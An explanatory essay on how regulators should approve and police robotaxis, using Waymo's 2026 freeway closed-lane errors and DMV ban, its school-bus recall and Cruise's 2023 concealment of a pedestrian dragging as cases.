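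This favours approving each expansion separately, as California's system partly does. The regulator needs only modest evidence to allow 100 cars and can demand much more before allowing 4,000. Zoox's federal limit of 2,500 vehicles a year is a weaker safeguard than it seems, since within two years Zoox could have more cars than Waymo had in October 2026. NHTSA's power to decide where and how those cars operate is more important. With small steps, a good company may wait months for approval while people continue to crash, so the regulator should announce in advance what record would qualify a company for the next expansion, and decide promptly once a company has it.

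### The company's evidence or someone else's

Whoever decides, companies have to supply most of the evidence, because only they have the software, the logs and the engineers who understand them. An outside tester with a week on a closed course would learn far less than the company does from its own simulations. Companies also fear that outsiders will leak their secrets. In response, the DMV promised to include confidentiality terms in its contracts with outside experts.

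But a company also knows which evidence would hurt it. The DMV took away Cruise's permit in 2023 after claims that the company had shown officials a crash video but paused it before the car dragged a pedestrian. NHTSA has long invited companies to publish voluntary safety assessments, but it does not approve them or comment on them. Covington says companies have tended to submit high-level descriptions of their products.

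Independent testing can fail too. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and cut emissions while it ran. Researchers found the higher emissions by measuring cars on ordinary roads. Manufacturers also chose and paid Europe's technical services, which gave the services an incentive to please them, and the EU tightened its supervision of the services after the scandal. An assessor for robotaxis should answer to the regulator, even if the companies pay for it through a levy.

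Outside requirements have public support. In a 2026 poll cited by the Assembly committee, 61% of Americans said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns about driverless cars, though the group that commissioned the poll, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, campaigns for such rules.

A regulator can check a company's work without repeating all of it. It could pick a few dozen test runs at random from the company's logs and ask for the raw recordings, including those of failures. It could also test the car in situations the company hadn't seen in advance, and change them each time so that nobody could tune the software to pass. These checks would cover only a small part of what the car may meet, but a company that expected them would have more reason to report its failures honestly.

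## What should happen when a system with a good crash record repeats an error?

A regulator may find that a company's cars keep making the same dangerous mistake without hurting anyone. California's DMV faced this problem in November 2026, when Waymo's cars were still driving into closed freeway lanes even though the company had recalled its software in June to keep them out.

### From the first freeway rides to the ban

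Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. A year later it offered them in five of its operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Waymo described the first errors in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 April 2026 one of its cars in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones closing a lane and into lanes where construction was under way.

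Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide and found that its software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case, a car might enter a closed lane to get away from merging traffic, for example. Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo updated the software on all 3,871 affected cars. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones better and give them higher priority. It also slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one, to make a collision less severe if the rest of the fix failed. Waymo gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a closure.

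According to the filing, Waymo began to resume freeway operations on 25 June. Sataua dates the gradual return of freeway rides to late July, so the June date may refer to driving without paying passengers.

The errors recurred in the autumn, when Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. These seem to include the incident in which three cars entered the closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Sataua dates it to 5 November, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* puts it in the following week, which would fit the three incidents on 9 November.

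At about the same time, a Waymo on Interstate 280 came up behind Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to Rivers, it tried to pass them and drove briefly onto the shoulder, until the police blocked the shoulder too.

On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an imminent hazard. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. To return to California's freeways, it must give the DMV sufficient evidence that its cars detect and safely handle roadworks, emergency vehicles and similar hazards, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

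Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 cars, apparently its whole fleet. One concerns the closed lanes. When Rivers wrote on 30 November, Waymo was still working on a remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

The other recall concerns intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand, and is separate from the incident on Interstate 280. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) explains that it followed a collision. A Waymo had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked the officer from view. A human driver told to wait would usually keep waiting if a lorry passed between her and the officer, but the Waymo apparently did not. Waymo finished updating its cars to correct this by 6 November, before it filed the recall.

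### Why act before anyone is hurt?

Waymo has reported no collisions in the 24 closed-lane entries (13 in the spring and 11 in the autumn). By the 3/*n* rule, this shows only that fewer than about one in eight such entries leads to a collision. Even that assumes the entries were independent, which is doubtful when seven cars make the same mistake in the same area on the same day.

A collision in a closed lane could also be unusually severe, because a closure puts workers on foot where drivers normally travel at 65 miles an hour. Cones give them little protection from a car that drives through. A car that needs 21 metres to stop from 25 miles an hour needs about 120 metres from 65.

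Waymo's good crash record is weak evidence about this danger, because the company's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. Even a record that included freeways could look excellent until a car hit a road crew. Similarly, the Lion Air 737 MAX that crashed had landed safely on its previous flight despite the same sensor fault.

The DMV also had reason to worry because the errors came back after a fix. When the same error happens after a recall, it suggests that the company misunderstood the fault or didn't test the remedy well enough. DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman stressed in his statement to KQED that the latest incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions".

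It made sense for the DMV to restrict Waymo's whole fleet rather than just the cars that had made the mistake, because the cars share their software and a fault in one is probably a fault in thousands. If a human driver strays into a closure, the police can stop her, and her mistake doesn't make other drivers more likely to do the same.

### Could the ban cost lives?

Waymo says it puts safety first, and notes that the recent freeway incidents caused no injuries or collisions and that it has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. One could even argue that the ban is dangerous, because some people who would have taken a Waymo will now drive themselves or hire a human driver. Others will take a Waymo through city streets, where crashes are more common per mile than on freeways.

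For a rough estimate of the ban's effect, suppose it moves a million miles of freeway travel a week from Waymo's cars to human drivers. After twelve weeks, human drivers would have covered 12 million extra miles. At the national rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, that would cause about 0.14 deaths.

The ban also prevents entries into closed lanes. At the autumn rate of 11 in 40 days, Waymo's cars would have made about 23 more in those twelve weeks. The ban therefore saves lives on balance if more than about one in 160 such entries would have killed somebody (0.14 ÷ 23). The length of the ban doesn't change this threshold, since the deaths it causes and the entries it prevents both grow with time.

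The million miles is an invented figure, and the other assumptions favour Waymo. The calculation assumes Waymo's cars would otherwise never kill anyone on a freeway, and it uses a death rate for all roads although freeways are safer than most. Nobody knows what proportion of closed-lane entries would be fatal, but 24 harmless ones are far too few to show that it is below one in 160. The DMV's decision was reasonable on the evidence it had.

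The argument that restricting Waymo's cars would endanger lives is much stronger against a ban on all roads than against the freeway ban. The company's record is good on city streets, where it has driven most, and the closed-lane fault concerns freeways. Stopping the whole service would have sent several hundred thousand rides a week in California back to human drivers without protecting any more freeway workers. The freeway ban would also become harder to justify if Waymo had strong evidence of a fix and the DMV took months to read it.

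### The school-bus recall

Waymo had already had trouble fixing an error permanently. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains why its cars sometimes stopped for a bus and then drove on too early.

The software was designed to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. That feature had caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus and drove off to get out of the way while children were still getting on or off. This manoeuvre was illegal and dangerous, although the two features that combined to produce it had each seemed sensible.

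Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then kept going. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo updated the software on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

NHTSA had opened an inquiry in October after a media report of one incident. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, so NHTSA inferred that similar incidents had probably happened before. The school district in Austin, Texas, then documented 19. According to The Robot Report, the district said that a student was still in the road in one case, and that five of the incidents happened after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while buses were picking up and dropping off students.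 Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall.

The district's request was sensible. Waymo would have lost some rides by pausing for a few hours on school days, but it could have kept most of its service running while engineers checked the fix.

Waymo filed the recall on 10 December 2025. Eleven months later, NHTSA opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, to find out whether the remedy had worked. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every car had the new software.

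Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after the software fix, which suggests that the fix was incomplete but doesn't show that it was useless. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while cars with the new software have been driving for nearly a year. If the fix had changed nothing and NHTSA's count covers the whole period, more than four-fifths of the incidents should have come after the fix. If only a bare majority did, incidents became much rarer. Outsiders can't check the proportion because the total is hidden, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

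Waymo says it has had no citations since March. That is mildly encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car gets a citation only if an officer or a camera catches it. The software may not be the only cause. In one school-bus case, a remote assistant gave a Waymo incorrect information, and preventing a repeat would probably require a change in how staff work.

Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. If Waymo's cars do it less often, replacing human drivers with them might still protect children overall. But doing better than a poor human average doesn't justify leaving a known fault in place, because a company can correct an error in all of its cars, which isn't possible with human drivers.

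### How to show that a fix works

A company can start by replaying the sensor recordings from all 24 closed-lane entries and checking that the new software keeps the car out each time. Engineers then need to let the simulated traffic react to the car, because a car that avoids the closed lane may have to merge between two lorries.

Passing these tests is necessary but fairly easy, since the engineers had those 24 cases when they designed the fix. The DMV should therefore add closures that Waymo hasn't seen, with different lighting and cone spacing.

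Waymo also needs to test its cars at real closures, and they may encounter too few in ordinary driving. Highway departments announce many closures in advance, so Waymo could send test cars to them every night with specialists at the wheel. If a car headed for a closed lane, the specialist would take over and the test would count as a failure.

The table shows how many approaches this would take under the 3/*n* rule. It assumes that ten test cars each pass five closures a night, and that the whole fleet would normally meet 500 closures a week. These figures are invented.

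| Claim the tests can support | Approaches needed without a failure | Nights of testing | What the fleet might still do at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters fewer than 1 closure in 100 | 300 | 6 | Five entries a week |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 60 | One entry every two weeks |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 600 | One entry every five months |

With 500 closures a week, the autumn's 11 entries into closed lanes would be about one per 260 closures. Six nights without a failure would therefore be too few to show even that the new software was better than the old. Two months of testing could show a clear improvement, but the fleet might still enter a closed lane every two weeks.

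Ten cars passing the same row of cones also provide much less information than ten cars passing different rows. The Phoenix cars missed ramp signs, while the Bay Area cars drove between cones. A thousand successful approaches to closed ramps would be poor evidence that the cars can handle cones, so the company should report its results separately for each kind of closure.

Road testing can't practically cover every kind of closure thoroughly, so the DMV also needs a reason to believe that the fix addresses the cause. Waymo could show which part of the software made each of the 11 autumn cars enter a closed lane, and explain why the June update hadn't prevented it. If some of those cars recognised the closure and entered anyway, improving recognition won't fix the error in those cases. A fix is more likely to work at closures engineers haven't tested if they understand why it works.

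A period without repeat errors after the update isn't enough to show that the update worked. Rivers mentions no entries into closures between the return of freeway rides in late July and the end of September. If there were none, the June fix would have looked successful for about two months. But Waymo was bringing the service back gradually, so its cars may have met few difficult closures. Judging the fix requires knowing how many closures the cars met as well as how many they entered, and the summer recall filing didn't say how many they met.

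The company also has to check whether the fix causes new errors. A car that is more sensitive to signs of a construction zone might brake hard for a single cone on the shoulder and be hit from behind. The school-bus fault came from an attempt to improve the software's predictions, so a later release could likewise undo the closed-lane fix. Engineers therefore need to repeat the closure tests before every major release.

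After that, Waymo could return in stages, beginning with a few driverless cars kept away from known closures. The DMV's published condition requires sufficient evidence but doesn't give a number. Unless Waymo and the DMV agree in advance how many approaches each stage requires, Waymo may be tempted to explain away the next entry as an unusual case, and the DMV to demand more evidence simply because the last recall failed.

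### What Cruise left out

The DMV's order against Waymo concerned how its cars drove. Two years before Waymo's first freeway rides, the DMV had also lost confidence in what a company told it.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and drove away. The robotaxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over with the woman underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

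Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. The company told journalists that another driver had fled and that its own car had braked, but left out the dragging. It met state and federal officials that day and played them a video of the crash. The DMV later said that the video it saw ended at the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video.

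Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had intended to rely on the video to show what happened, and that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it. The firm blamed bad judgement and a hostile attitude to regulators rather than a plan to deceive them. But even on this account, people at a meeting about the crash knew the most important fact about it and didn't mention it.

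On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service. It said the cars were unsafe for the public and the company had misrepresented safety information. The state's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, also suspended Cruise's permit. The company stopped driverless operations across the country two days later.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars to correct the pull-over fault. It never regained its driverless permits in California. In November 2024 it admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Its written account for NHTSA had left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, citing the time and money it would take to expand in a competitive market. The cover-up wasn't the only reason the service ended,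 but by then Cruise had lost a year of driverless operation and many of its leaders.

### Which kind of confidence was lost?

A regulator that loses confidence in a car's performance can often limit its response to the conditions in which the car performs badly. The problems near freeway closures gave the DMV good reason to doubt Waymo's cars there, but little reason to doubt the crash data from city streets.

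If a company hides one crash, a regulator also has to doubt its mileage, test results and safety case, because they come from the same people. Banning its vehicles from one type of road wouldn't solve that problem, so a full suspension is easier to defend. Returning to service also requires different steps. Cruise could demonstrate a better pull-over manoeuvre in simulation, but to restore confidence in its reporting it had to change who dealt with regulators and let outsiders compare its accounts with the raw recordings.

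On the public evidence, Waymo's problems are mostly about performance. Its recall filings give dates, numbers of cars and an unflattering explanation of what went wrong. Its assurance to the Austin school district turned out to be wrong, but nothing public shows that the company knew this at the time. Even if the mistake was honest, two remedies apparently didn't work, so the DMV and NHTSA should rely less on Waymo's own judgement that a fix works and ask for more evidence they can check themselves.

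Regulators could also rely less on companies' willingness to disclose errors. NHTSA opened its school-bus inquiry because of a media report, although Waymo's monitoring had recorded a case weeks earlier. Federal reporting rules for robotaxis focus on crashes, so regulators can easily miss a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting a child. NHTSA could require companies to submit a report and the recording within a few days of each illegal school-bus pass or entry into a closed lane.

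Such a rule would work better if companies could expect a narrower penalty for an error they report than for one they hide. If the DMV had suspended Waymo's driverless permits altogether over the closed lanes, as it suspended Cruise's after the dragging, the next company to find a similar fault would have had less reason to report it.
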